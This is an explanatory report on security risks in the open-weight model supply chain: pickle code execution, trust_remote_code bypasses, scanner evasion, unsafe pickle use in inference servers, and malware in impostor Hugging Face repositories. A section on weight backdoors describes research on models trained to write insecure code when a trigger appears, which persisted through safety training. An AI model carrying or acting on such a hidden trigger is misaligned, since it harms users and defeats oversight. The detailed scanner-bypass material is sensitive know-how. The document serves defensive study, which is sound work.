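# Backdoors in model weights and software vulnerabilities in the open-weight model supply chain

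## What runs when an open-weight model is loaded

An open-weight model is a machine-learning model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, usually without the training data. People mostly get such models from a hub, a website where each model has its own page, or repository. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) surveyed five hubs and counted 2,107,935 repositories on the largest, Hugging Face.

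A model's weights are numbers. To produce an answer from them, a computer needs programs that open the file, build the network, split text into pieces, do the arithmetic on a graphics processor and take requests from users. Some of these programs come from the same repository as the weights and others from elsewhere, and together with the weights they form the model's supply chain. Malware or a flaw in the software can give an attacker control of the computer, whereas a backdoor planted in the weights changes only what the model writes.

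### From the hub to the first answer

A user can load a model with one line of code in Transformers, Hugging Face's Python library for loading and running models, by calling the function `from_pretrained()` with the name of a repository. Hugging Face's *Loading models*, a guide in the library's documentation, describes what happens next. The library fetches a configuration, which gives attributes such as the number of layers and the size of the vocabulary. Modeling code, which for common designs is part of Transformers itself, defines the layers and the operations inside them. The library builds the network from the configuration and the code, fills it with random numbers, and then replaces those numbers with the trained weights. A tokenizer and a chat template prepare the user's message so that the model can answer it.

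| Part | Data or code | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Weight file, safetensors format | Data | The library reads it at loading |
| Weight file, pickle format | Can contain code | On opening |
| Configuration | Data, though it steers code | At loading |
| Tokenizer | Usually data; some repositories add a script | At loading and on every message |
| Chat template | Code, in a small template language | On every conversation |
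| Repository scripts | Code | At loading, if the user sets `trust_remote_code` |
| Kernels | Code, mostly compiled | At import and during every calculation |
| Inference server | Code | As long as it runs |
| Python packages | Code | On import, sometimes on installation |
| Container image | Code and data together | When the container starts |

Whether loading a weight file can run code depends partly on its format. Pickle, Python's own format for saving objects, can run code when a program opens the file. A safetensors file holds only data. According to the format description on the documentation site docs.rs, it begins with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header lists the type, shape and position of every tensor (block of numbers), and the raw data follows. PyTorch's *Safetensors* states that loading such a file cannot run arbitrary code, and the Transformers library loads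 this format by default where a repository offers it. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that an outside audit found no critical flaw leading to code execution, though it did find imprecise passages in the specification. A file that contains no code can still be unsafe to load, because the program that reads it can have bugs.

A chat model reads one long sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words, each with a number). The chat template is a program that turns a list of messages into that sequence, adding markers that show who is speaking. Hugging Face gives the example of two models, both descended from Mistral-7B, that expect different formats. The template can be stored in its own file or, as AWS's *Handling Custom Chat Templates and Tokenizers* explains, in a field of `tokenizer_config.json`, so a file that looks like a list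 of settings may contain a program.

A kernel here is a compiled routine for one of the model's calculations, not an operating system kernel. Transformers has been able to fetch kernels from the hub since version 4.50.0, released in March 2025, according to Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection*. The kernels come as Python packages, and importing a package runs the code in its `__init__.py` file.

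The inference server is the program that keeps the model in memory and answers requests, often from many people at once, so a flaw in it can expose more than one user's data. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026) describes such a flaw in versions of the Ollama server before 0.17.1. A crafted model file could make the server leak passwords for other services and parts of other users' conversations. The server also depends on Python packages, and many operators run the whole stack from a container image, a ready-made bundle of programs that runs partly isolated but shares the host's operating-system kernel.

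### The trust_remote_code setting

Some repositories need to include their own code. A laboratory that invents a new attention mechanism (the part of a network that weighs which earlier words matter) has to publish the Python that implements it, or every user would have to write their own. DeepSeek-R1's repository, for example, includes a script that defines a configuration class missing from the version of the Transformers library its users had. Transformers runs such scripts only if the user passes `trust_remote_code=True`. The scripts then run with the same privileges as any other program the user starts, which normally include reading files and opening network connections.

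Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 (1.74%) of the Hugging Face repositories. The shares on two smaller hubs, OpenCSG and ModelScope, were 3.20% and 4.65%. These are shares of repositories, not downloads, so they don't measure how often people turn the setting on.

Across all five hubs, the team collected 128,487 Python files and found that 67,009 of them could run during loading. Bandit, a program that searches Python for risky patterns, flagged 7.70% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, but about 78% of its findings there were `assert` statements, which look harmless. Semgrep, a similar tool, flagged 4.60%, mostly for unsafe ways of opening saved objects. Both results suggest careless code more than attacks. The team also ran four scanners built for malware and model files, among them ClamAV and PickleScan, which reported nothing in the code that runs at loading.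 This is weak evidence that the code is safe, because these scanners mainly inspect saved model files and barely check the scripts beside them.

When the setting is `False`, the default, no code from the repository should run. Several discoveries in 2026 showed that this protection depended on how the library was implemented.

Pluto Security found that Transformers copied every field of a downloaded `config.json` onto an internal object, including fields meant only for the library's own use. One of these fields selected the attention routine. If its value had the form "owner/name", the library treated it as the address of a kernel repository, downloaded the package and imported it. A line in `config.json` could therefore run an attacker's code even when `trust_remote_code` was set to `False`. According to Pluto Security, the flaw affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and only on machines that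 also had the optional `kernels` package. The advisory record, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2289* (2026), lists every version before 5.3.0, but Pluto Security's range is more credible because it is based on when the faulty code was added. The firm counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions before the fix. The `kernels` package had about 1.7 million downloads over the same period, which is a better guide to the number of exposed installations.

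A configuration file could also override the user's setting. When Transformers 5.2.0 loaded LightGlue, a model for matching points between images, it took the value of `trust_remote_code` for one nested component from the downloaded file, even if the user had set it to `False`, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026).

Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image and video models, had a different weakness. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) showed that the library checked for custom code before it chose which code to import. If the user named no custom script, the later step turned Python's empty value, `None`, into a file name and looked for `None.py`. The check did not look for that file, so any code in it would run, and the user would still get a working model. The library also downloaded the configuration and the remaining files in separate requests, about 0.3 seconds apart in the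 paper's tests, so an attacker who changed the repository between them could get past the check. Targeting one chosen victim this way is impractical, but on a popular repository some users would happen to be downloading at the moment of the change. Version 0.38.0 moved the check to the point where the library imports code. Hugging Face also advises users of custom models to pin a commit hash, an identifier for one exact version of a repository, which prevents changes between requests from affecting the download. The pinned version must itself be clean.

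Some failures of the setting are less serious than others. In September 2026 CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, reported that Transformers 4.57.0 to 5.16.1 could save a repository's script to disk before asking for consent. Hugging Face confirmed the defect and fixed it in 5.17.0, but disputed a severity score of 7.8 out of 10 and proposed 4.3, because the script still did not run without consent. CERT/CC suggested that a later, trusted load might use the saved file. Hugging Face replied that two repositories cannot share a saved path, because each path includes the commit hash of its source, and asked for a demonstration. Hugging Face has the stronger argument on the published facts.

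### Vulnerability, malware and weight backdoor

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, usually accidental, that lets an attacker make it do what its makers did not intend. llama.cpp, a program for running models on personal computers, had one in its code for reading GGUF, a format that packs weights, settings and chat template into a single file. NVD's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026) describes an integer overflow, in which a size calculation exceeded the largest number its variable could hold and wrapped round to a small one. The program then reserved too little memory and copied at least 528 bytes from the file past the end of that memory. An attacker who writes the file chooses those bytes. An earlier fix for a similar bug in the same source file had missed some places, which build b8146 corrected.

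Malware is code written to harm whoever runs it. Pluto Security describes Open-OSS/privacy-filter, a Hugging Face repository that drew roughly 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. It carried a program that stole browser data, Discord credentials, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys people use to log in to other machines. The victim only had to start `loader.py` or `start.bat` for the theft to work, and no software had to malfunction.

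A coding assistant with a weight backdoor might write sound programs until a certain date appears in the prompt, then start inserting exploitable mistakes. The safetensors file can be flawless and the loader free of bugs, because somebody trained or edited the behaviour into the weights. The date is the trigger, the input that switches the behaviour on, and the insecure code is the payload. "Payload" also refers to whatever an attacker's program does once it runs. For their experiments in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models of this sort, using an eight-token trigger that brings out insecure code.

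In February 2026 Microsoft, where Bullwinkel and colleagues work, made the same distinction between a language model's weights and the code that turns them into output. An attacker can tamper with either. Tampering with the code is ordinary malware, and conventional security practice and malware scanning are the first line of defence against it. Tampering with the weights is model poisoning, in which the model learns what Microsoft describes as a "conditional instruction" to carry out the attacker's chosen activity when the trigger phrase appears. The distinction covers only deliberate tampering, so it excludes the llama.cpp error. A malicious chat template doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it is code but affects the model's answers.

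### The conditional policy

Bullwinkel and colleagues define a triggered model by its behaviour. Let $x$ be the input, $y$ the output and $T$ the trigger. The probability that the model gives $y$ in response to $x$ is then

$$p(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p_t(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p_b(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $p_b$ is the baseline policy, the model's ordinary behavior, and $p_t$ is the target policy, the behavior the attacker wants. One set of weights produces both. For the coding assistant, $T$ is the date, $p_b$ is to write sound code, and $p_t$ is to write insecure code.

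The formula looks like an "if" statement in a program, but the weight file contains no such statement. A chat template can contain the line `if tools is defined`, an example from Hugging Face, and a reader can search for that line and see what it does. Even compiled or deliberately obscured software contains the condition as an instruction, which an analyst may be able to find with enough work. A weight file contains the names and shapes of its tensors, followed by millions or billions of numbers. Training can spread the rule across many of these numbers, which the model also uses for its ordinary work. The code that runs the model describes only the general arithmetic and does not mention the date.

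The remaining option is to try inputs. Many modern models have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, which gives about 3 × 10²² possible sequences of five tokens and about 10³⁶ of eight, far too many to test. The search is easier than these figures suggest because the condition $T \in x$ is an idealisation, and part of a trigger is often enough. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that in their smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the behaviour roughly half the time. Microsoft's scanner makes use of this, but it has to run the model to do so.

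### Six questions for a suspect model

Anyone handling a suspect model needs to know where the fault is, what triggers it, whether someone intended it, what inspection can reveal, what isolation prevents and how to repair it. The answers differ sharply between the three examples.

| | Memory error in llama.cpp | Password-stealing script | Date-triggered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the fault lives | The code that reads GGUF files | A script in the repository | The weights |
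| What sets it off | Opening a crafted file | Running the script | The date in a prompt |
| Intended? | No, though whoever crafts the file means harm | Yes | Usually |
| What inspection can show | The faulty calculation, in the source code | Suspicious commands, unless the author disguised them | Little from reading; tests cover only the inputs tried |
| What isolation stops | Access to the rest of the machine, if the sandbox holds | Theft of anything outside the sandbox | Nothing in the answer itself |
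| How to repair it | Install build b8146 or later | Delete it and replace the stolen credentials | Replace the weights, or retrain and test again |

The last column includes the word "usually" because the people who trained a backdoored model may not have intended the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues allow for three cases. An attacker may control the training and upload the result, an attacker may plant poisoned pages on the web in the hope that a developer will train on them, or a well-meaning user may include poisoned data by mistake. The finished weights may look the same in all three cases.

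Isolation means using a sandbox, which limits the files, networks and devices a program can reach. A sandbox can keep a password stealer from reaching passwords, but the insecure code from the date-triggered model leaves the sandbox as an ordinary answer and does its damage later, wherever someone runs it.

Vulnerabilities are the easiest to repair because users can check the version number to see whether they have the fix, but they still have to install it. Nearly three months after Transformers 5.3.0 fixed the configuration vulnerability, vulnerable versions still made up around 23% of the library's weekly downloads, according to Pluto Security. Users can't be as certain that retraining has removed a backdoor. In 2024 experiments by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, which Bullwinkel and colleagues cite, several kinds of safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour.

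## Flaws in loading and serving code: pickle files and inference servers

PyTorch, the main library for building neural networks, adopted pickle for its model files in 2018. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) credits that decision with making pickle the industry standard. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost all the malicious models on Hugging Face use the format.

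### Why opening a pickle file can run code

A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object. Python runs them on a small virtual machine that keeps intermediate results on a stack, where each new item goes on top. Most instructions are harmless, such as those that put a number on the stack or gather several items into a list. `GLOBAL` imports a function or class by name and puts it on the stack. `REDUCE` takes a function and its arguments off the stack, calls the function and puts the result in their place. When the instructions end, the top item on the stack is the loaded object.

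Many objects need such calls because plain values are not enough to rebuild them. Kellas and colleagues give the example of a tensor class that keeps its numbers in a separate file. The class has a method named `__reduce__`, which returns the file's name and a function that reads the file. Saving the object writes both into the pickle, and loading the pickle calls the function with the file's name as its argument.

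The pickle format doesn't limit which functions a file can name, so an attacker can name one that runs operating-system commands and supply a command as its argument. When someone loads the model, Python calls that function with all of that person's privileges. This happens before the model processes any input, and the remaining instructions can still produce a working network, so the victim may notice nothing. Researchers have publicised the danger since 2011, but there is no simple fix because pickle is designed to call functions.

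Safer formats have reduced the exposure but not eliminated it. Kellas and colleagues surveyed Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found that about 44.9% contained a pickle model in March 2025. These repositories drew over 2.1 billion downloads a month, of which about 1.7 billion went to repositories that also offered safetensors. The other 400 million went to pickle-only repositories, and this figure is a better measure of how many people have no alternative to pickle. Most large language models now come as safetensors, though people who fine-tune them sometimes upload a pickle file of training settings with the new weights.

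### Malicious models on Hugging Face

*Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) describes the first systematic search for such models. The search tool, MalHug, ran for over three months on a copy of Hugging Face kept by Ant Group, a financial technology company. It covered 705,991 models and 176,386 datasets, totaling 179.4 terabytes.

MalHug examined pickle files without loading them. It listed each file's instructions, picked out those that can lead to code execution, and translated suspicious files back into readable Python. It then checked whether information from a sensitive source, such as the computer's environment variables, could reach a risky destination, such as a network connection. Finally, it compared the code with known patterns of malicious commands. For models made with Keras, another neural-network library, it examined Lambda layers, which can contain custom Python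 code.

The search found 91 malicious models and 9 malicious dataset scripts. Seventy-six of the models used pickle or a close relative, and 15 used Keras Lambda layers. The 91 models amount to about one in every 7,800 repositories, and some were harmless demonstrations by researchers. The team could not measure how many MalHug missed because no labelled collection existed to test it on, so the true number could be higher.

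One repository, "baller10", opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's computer to the attacker's that lets the attacker run commands on the victim's computer. The same account had uploaded ten malicious models, which connected to addresses in countries including Sri Lanka, Germany and Poland.

MalHug's counts also show that the name of an imported function reveals little about whether a model is malicious. The function `getattr`, which fetches part of an object by name, appeared 3,775 times in pickle models. Hugging Face labels it unsafe, but Zhao and colleagues found no malicious use of it. The function `exec`, which runs text as code, appeared only 27 times.

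Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned*, last updated in July 2026, describes a later case. A Hugging Face account uploaded several files with PyTorch's `.pth` extension, at least two of them only 495 bytes long, far too small for a useful model. Loading one made the computer download and run another program. In one case that program came from the same Hugging Face repository and connected to VShell, a remote-control tool that lets its operator run commands and transfer files. The attacker hid the controlling server behind Cloudflare Tunnel, a legitimate service. Hugging Face was already showing a warning on the files when Rapid7 examined them.

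### Why scanners miss malicious pickles

Hugging Face scans every file that users upload. It acknowledges that one of its scanners, the antivirus program ClamAV, doesn't cover pickle exploits, so another scan extracts the names of the functions that a pickle imports. PickleScan, a similar open-source tool, compares the imported names with a blocklist of dangerous functions and modules.

A blocklist of dangerous functions can never be complete. Few Python functions exist mainly to run commands, but many ordinary library functions call one of them internally. Liu and colleagues searched Python's built-in modules and three common libraries, NumPy, SymPy and Pandas, and found 133 functions that an attacker could use. Of these, 68 could run arbitrary code, and most of the rest could read or write files. The best of four scanners, Protect AI's online service, missed 89% of the 133, and the others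 missed nearly all. The team searched for these functions deliberately, so the figures don't measure how much of the malware in circulation gets past scanners. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) reports that Hugging Face's live scanners also failed to detect a malicious pickle that the firm uploaded to a test repository. The Hacker News (2025) reported another blocklist bypass, CVE-2025-46417, which let a pickle send out private information through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses.

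Scanners can also read a file differently from the program that loads it. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) describes two such flaws in PickleScan. In the first, the scanner chose its method by the file's extension, whereas PyTorch looks at the contents, so a misleading extension made the scan fail on a file that PyTorch would load. NVD's *CVE-2025-10155* lists PickleScan versions up to 0.0.30 as affected by this flaw. The second involved ZIP archives, which PyTorch usually uses to store models. A wrong checksum in the archive stopped the scanner, but PyTorch ignores these checksums and loaded the model.

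The third flaw JFrog found was in PickleScan's blocklist. The scanner compared full module names, so it rated a file "suspicious" instead of "dangerous" when the file used a class from a submodule of a blocked package. JFrog reported all three flaws in June 2025, and PickleScan's maintainers fixed them in version 0.0.31 that September. JFrog also advises organisations to remove models whose scans fail for any reason. Organisations following that rule would have rejected the files with the misleading extension and the wrong checksum.

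Liu and colleagues found many more mismatches. Five machine-learning frameworks had 22 routes from a model file to the pickle inside it, many through nested archives or compression, and all four scanners missed 19 of them. Seven of nine ways to make scanning software fail with an error also got past every scanner.

An allowlist, which permits only named functions, would catch dangerous functions that nobody has catalogued yet. JFrog argues against relying on one because strict lists delay developers and encourage them to turn the protection off. JFrog has a commercial interest in this argument, since it sells scanning based partly on blocklists, but there is evidence for its concern. Hugging Face's scanner combines both kinds of list and leaves users to judge any function that is on neither. Liu and colleagues expect users to stop reading warnings if they repeatedly see them on harmless models.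 Even a careful reader would struggle, since some of the dangerous functions have names that sound harmless.

### PyTorch's weights_only mode

PyTorch has its own allowlist. When `weights_only` is set to `True`, the library permits only a small set of functions it needs to rebuild weights, and stops if the file refers to any other function. This setting became the default in version 2.6.0.

The mode also blocks some harmless models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories and found that 219, or 15.4%, contained at least one model that the mode blocks. People downloaded those repositories 79.6 million times in a month. Some libraries avoid the problem by turning the protection off for their users. Flair, a library for analysing text, does this in its own loading function, and so does NVIDIA's NeMo. People who follow Flair's instructions may not know that the protection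 is off.

The `weights_only=True` mode has also had security flaws. Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434* reproduces the report by Ji'an Zhou, who found that a crafted file could run commands even with this setting on. PyTorch's documentation had described the mode as safe. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* confirms that the flaw affected PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier and that version 2.6.0 fixed it. The flaw exposed people who had turned the setting on specifically to open untrusted files.

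OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856* describes a memory error that Zhou later found in the same loader. The loader did not check that an instruction for adding dictionary entries was acting on a dictionary, or that the number of values a file declared matched the data it contained. A malicious file could therefore corrupt the heap, the memory that a program reserves as it runs, and possibly execute code. An allowlist does not stop this attack, because the file need not name a forbidden function. PyTorch 2.10.0 fixed the error, which belongs to the same class as llama.cpp's overflow in reading GGUF files.

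Attackers can also target the software around the loader. In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) built 3,000 malicious models in three groups of 1,000. One group relied on a Python package that replaced `OrderedDict`, a standard class on PyTorch's allowlist, with a version that also ran commands. The `weights_only` mode stopped only 39 of these 1,000 models. All five scanners on Hugging Face passed an uploaded example.

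The result is less damaging to `weights_only` than it looks because the victim must first install the attacker's package. A package can run code when a program imports it, so the attacker may not need the model at all. Pradhan and colleagues found 31 `requirements.txt` files, which list packages to install, in the 3,000 most-liked text-generation repositories. The attack is still plausible where users install every package a repository lists, and a scanner that examines only the model file will not detect the altered package.

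Kellas and colleagues also tested several defences on 84 malicious models, both real and synthetic, and 252 harmless ones. Their tool, PickleBall, analyses the source code of a machine-learning library to identify which functions its models legitimately need, then enforces a separate allowlist for each kind of model. The table shows their results alongside those of Pradhan and colleagues, who used 3,000 harmless models for comparison. ModelTracer loads the model and monitors its system calls, while Fickling analyses the file's instructions without running them.

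| Defence | Malicious models caught, Kellas and colleagues (of 84) | Harmless models blocked or flagged (of 252) | Malicious models caught, Pradhan and colleagues (of 3,000) | Harmless models blocked or flagged (of 3,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Not tested | Not tested | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | 75 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| ModelTracer | 44 | 0 | 2,681 | 0 |
| Fickling | Not tested | Not tested | 3,000 | 2,834 |
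| `weights_only` | 84 | 95 | 2,039 | 54 |
| PickleBall | 84 | 51 | Not tested | Not tested |

ModelScan's detections fell from 75 of 84 to none, which shows how much a blocklist depends on attackers using functions already on it. Fickling caught everything in the larger test, but it also flagged 94% of the harmless models, so its warnings carried almost no information.

ModelTracer's two scores seem to differ mainly because the malicious models in the two tests behaved differently. The tool raises an alarm for a few system calls, such as those that start a program or open a connection. The payloads of Pradhan and colleagues consisted of commands and reverse shells, which trigger those calls. Several models in the smaller test instead read or wrote files, which ModelTracer does not count as malicious.

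The false alarm rate of `weights_only` varies just as widely, from 38% to under 2%. All 95 harmless models it refused in the smaller test came from four libraries for text, speech and image analysis. Pradhan and colleagues tested popular text-generation models, which rarely need unusual functions, so the lower figure is probably the relevant one for someone running a language model.

PickleBall accepted 79.8% of the harmless models, compared with 62.3% for `weights_only`, and added a median of 1.75% to loading time. It needs the library's source code and the name of the model class, which makes it hard to apply to a whole hub. An attacker might combine permitted functions to do harm, although Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack on PickleBall.

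### What safetensors removes and what it leaves

Safetensors avoids the question of which functions to permit, because the format has no instruction for calling one. The header in front of the raw numbers might describe a tensor of 4,096 by 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers. Each number takes two bytes, so the tensor must occupy

$$4096 \times 4096 \times 2 = 33{,}554{,}432 \text{ bytes}$$

The loader can compare this with the start and end positions in the header and reject the file if they don't match. PyTorch's pickle loader lacked a similar check before version 2.10.0. A simple format makes such checks easier to write, but every program that reads the format still has to implement them correctly.

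Zhao and colleagues classified fifteen model formats by their vulnerability to code injection and rated safetensors, GGUF and ONNX (a format for moving models between frameworks) as secure. The rating covers code inside the file, not flaws in the program that reads it, such as the llama.cpp overflow. A GGUF file can also carry a harmful chat template or hidden bytes that another program extracts.

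Switching to safetensors protects a user only from malicious code in the weight file, not from the repository's scripts or configuration. The repository may also keep an old pickle copy of the same weights, which an older program could load. Conversion doesn't change the weights, so a backdoored model converted from pickle to safetensors still has its backdoor.

### Pickle in inference servers

Large inference servers split their work among several processes, sometimes on different machines, and these processes have to exchange Python objects. Several projects sent the objects through ZeroMQ, a messaging library whose Python version includes a function, `recv_pyobj()`, that passes bytes from the network directly to pickle. Anyone who can send a message to a socket that uses this function can run code on the server. The attack does not require the operator to download a malicious model, so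 model scanners and the safetensors format do not prevent it.

Oligo Security found this flaw in 2024 in Meta's Llama Stack, whose sockets accepted messages without checking the sender. The firm then found nearly identical code in NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, in vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source servers, and in Modular's Max Server. Developers had copied files between projects. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with a comment that it was adapted from vLLM, and Modular borrowed from both. Oligo named the pattern ShadowMQ and published its account in November 2025, as The Hacker News (2025) reported. The table shows what each project had done by that month.

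| Project | Identifier | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON, October 2024 |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Made a newer, safe engine the default, May 2025 |
| TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Added authentication of messages, May 2025 |
| Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with msgpack, June 2025 |
| SGLang | None given | Incomplete fixes |
| Sarathi-Serve (Microsoft research project) | None given | No fix |

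Some of these fixes are more thorough than others. JSON and msgpack carry only plain data, so replacing pickle with either removes the means of running code. NVIDIA instead added an HMAC, a code that the sender computes from the message and a secret key. The server can then reject messages from anyone who lacks the key, but an attacker who obtains it could again send a harmful pickle. The vLLM fix protects operators who use the default engine, but those who chose to keep the old engine presumably remained vulnerable.

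Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets open to the public internet, some of which clearly belonged to working inference servers. The firm searched for the greeting that ZeroMQ sends when a connection opens, which shows that a server uses the library but not whether it uses pickle unsafely. The number of vulnerable servers is therefore unknown, but it must be smaller. Even before a fix is available, operators can greatly reduce the risk by limiting the socket to an internal network, though this doesn't stop an attacker who already controls another machine on that network.

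### Identifiers, patches and version checks

Repair normally begins when somebody reports a flaw and it receives a CVE identifier, a number that everyone can use to refer to it. Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) shows that the number for the `weights_only` bypass was reserved on 8 April 2025 and published ten days later. Other databases add their own numbers. OSV's *PYSEC-2025-41* (2025) covers the same flaw and links to its CVE and GitHub identifiers, so software can use any one of them to find the others.

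The OSV record also gives the affected versions in a form that software can read. A checker compares the installed version, $v$, with the version that introduced the flaw and the one that fixed it. It raises a warning when

$$v_{\text{introduced}} \le v < v_{\text{fixed}}$$

For CVE-2025-32434, the first value is 0 and the second is 2.6.0, which covers every release before 2.6.0. The program must compare the parts of each version as numbers, because alphabetical order would wrongly place 2.10.0 before 2.6.0. A computer with PyTorch 2.6.0 passes this check but fails the one for the later memory error, which requires 2.10.0.

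A fix in PyTorch does not reach every user at once. In January 2026, MITRE's *CVE-2026-24747*, the official record of the memory error, listed 2.10.0 as the fixed version. But Debian's *CVE-2026-24747*, an entry in that operating system's security tracker, lists the PyTorch packages in two releases, bookworm and trixie, as vulnerable. Linux distributions sometimes copy a fix into an older version without changing the main version number, so Debian users may need to check the tracker's status as well as the version.

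The urgency of an upgrade depends on how likely an attack is as well as how much damage it could do. CVE-2025-32434 has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, but Docker Scout shows an EPSS score of 0.00225, meaning an estimated chance of about 0.2% that attackers would exploit it within 30 days. In January 2026, the American cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation of the memory error, but rated its possible technical impact as total. Someone who loads only their own checkpoints can reasonably wait longer to upgrade than a service that opens files from strangers.

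Version checks cannot find a flaw that has no record. The ShadowMQ table gives no identifier for SGLang or Sarathi-Serve, and a search for vLLM's identifier would not find SGLang's copy of the flawed file. Developers may also postpone or decline a fix. Liu and colleagues reported two unsafe loading routes in NeMo to NVIDIA, which fixed one and postponed fixing the other for a year because closing it would have made the application unusable. The team behind TorchServe, a server for PyTorch models, considered a similar route an intended feature.

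An ordinary malicious pickle doesn't need a vulnerability, because the format is designed to let files run code when they are loaded. If one has already run, upgrading PyTorch does not remove whatever it installed. The owner has to rebuild the machine from a clean copy and replace every password and key that the malicious code could have read.

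## Impostor repositories and compromised packages: what signatures and fixed hashes prove

An attacker who can persuade people to run an ordinary script doesn't need a pickle file. In 2026, attackers copied the pages of well-known models on Hugging Face and took over a Python package that many AI applications use. In each case, the victims trusted a familiar name. Hashes and signatures can show that a file is the one a particular publisher released, but users have to know in advance which file or publisher to expect.

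### The copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter

In late April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter (`openai/privacy-filter`), an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text. On 7 May the security firm HiddenLayer identified password-stealing malware in an impostor repository, `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`, then near the top of Hugging Face's trending list. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) traces the attack from the copied page to the theft.

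The attacker copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's document about the model. The attacker changed only the instructions, which directed users to download the repository and run `start.bat` on Windows or `loader.py` on Linux and macOS. Because users ran the script themselves, the `trust_remote_code` setting did not protect them.

The first part of `loader.py` was a decoy, with a dummy model, an artificial dataset and fake training messages. The script then called a function misleadingly named `_verify_checksum_integrity()`. This function switched off the checks that confirm a web server's identity, decoded a hidden web address, fetched a command from it and passed the command to PowerShell, the Windows command shell. On Linux and macOS this step failed without an error message.

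On Windows, the command downloaded a batch file, which requested administrator rights and set Microsoft Defender to ignore the next file. The batch file then downloaded a 1.07 MB program and started it with full system privileges, through a scheduled task that imitated the updater for Microsoft's Edge browser. It deleted the task two seconds later. The final program, the password stealer, also took screenshots and session cookies, and checked for signs of a virtual machine or a debugger, which analysts use to observe malware safely.

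The repository contained only the first link in this chain. The command was on JSON Keeper, a public site for sharing snippets of data, so the attacker could replace the malware without editing the repository, as The Hacker News (2026) also noted. A scan of the repository would have covered the script but not the program it would eventually run.

HiddenLayer found the same JSON Keeper address in six repositories that the account anthfu uploaded on 24 April. Five had names typical of GGUF conversions, such as `anthfu/Bonsai-8B-gguf`. Volunteers publish many of the GGUF files on the hub, so users are accustomed to downloading famous models from unfamiliar accounts.

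The impostor topped the trending list, but HiddenLayer considers its roughly 244,000 downloads and 667 likes almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 504 had names made of a first name, a last name and three digits, and 153 had names made of an adjective, a noun and four digits. This is strong evidence that the likes were fake. The evidence about the downloads is indirect, and nobody has published a count of infected computers. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes another case of faked popularity, a November 2026 campaign in which, according to JFrog, the attackers' accounts gave one another some 340,000 GitHub stars.

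Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it, but this didn't help people who had already run the script. They need to wipe the computer and replace their passwords and keys. They also need to end their open browser sessions, because a stolen session cookie can let an attacker into an account that has two-factor authentication.

### Fake Qwen2 models

A later campaign used the repository's own loading code. Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories, across seven accounts, that posed as small test versions of Qwen2, an open-weight language model. The Russian news site SecurityLab covered the findings in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026). The attacker targeted people who run models on servers with graphics processors, which are valuable for mining cryptocurrency.

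The most popular repository, `MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny`, contained no model. If a user loaded it with `trust_remote_code=True`, its script installed a mining program, disguised it as a Linux system process and removed any rival miners. Some versions also opened a reverse shell. The repository had 28,412 downloads by 28 October. Antipov reports Pluto Security's warning that downloads are not the same as infected servers. Pluto Security estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000, which suggests that infections were either few or short. In one case, nine machines, apparently from a single cluster, started mining together and stopped about six minutes later.

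Hugging Face's automated checks missed the scripts because the scanners from Protect AI and JFrog looked for known malware and dangerous file formats. Hugging Face and ModelScope removed the accounts behind the first wave, but 19 new repositories appeared within days.

### Reclaimed names

Someone who typed `openai/privacy-filter` correctly would have received OpenAI's model, but a correct name is less reliable once its owner has given it up. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) of Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research group, showed that when an organisation deletes its Hugging Face account, anyone can register the same name and upload a model at the old address.

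If the owner deletes the account, programs that request the model receive an error, so their users learn that something has changed. The danger is harder to notice after a transfer. In an invented example, a company called Dentalligence buys DentalAI, moves DentalAI's models to its own account and deletes the old account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old address to the new one, so existing programs keep working. If an attacker then registers DentalAI and uploads a model with the old name, the redirect stops, and those programs download the attacker's model without an error.

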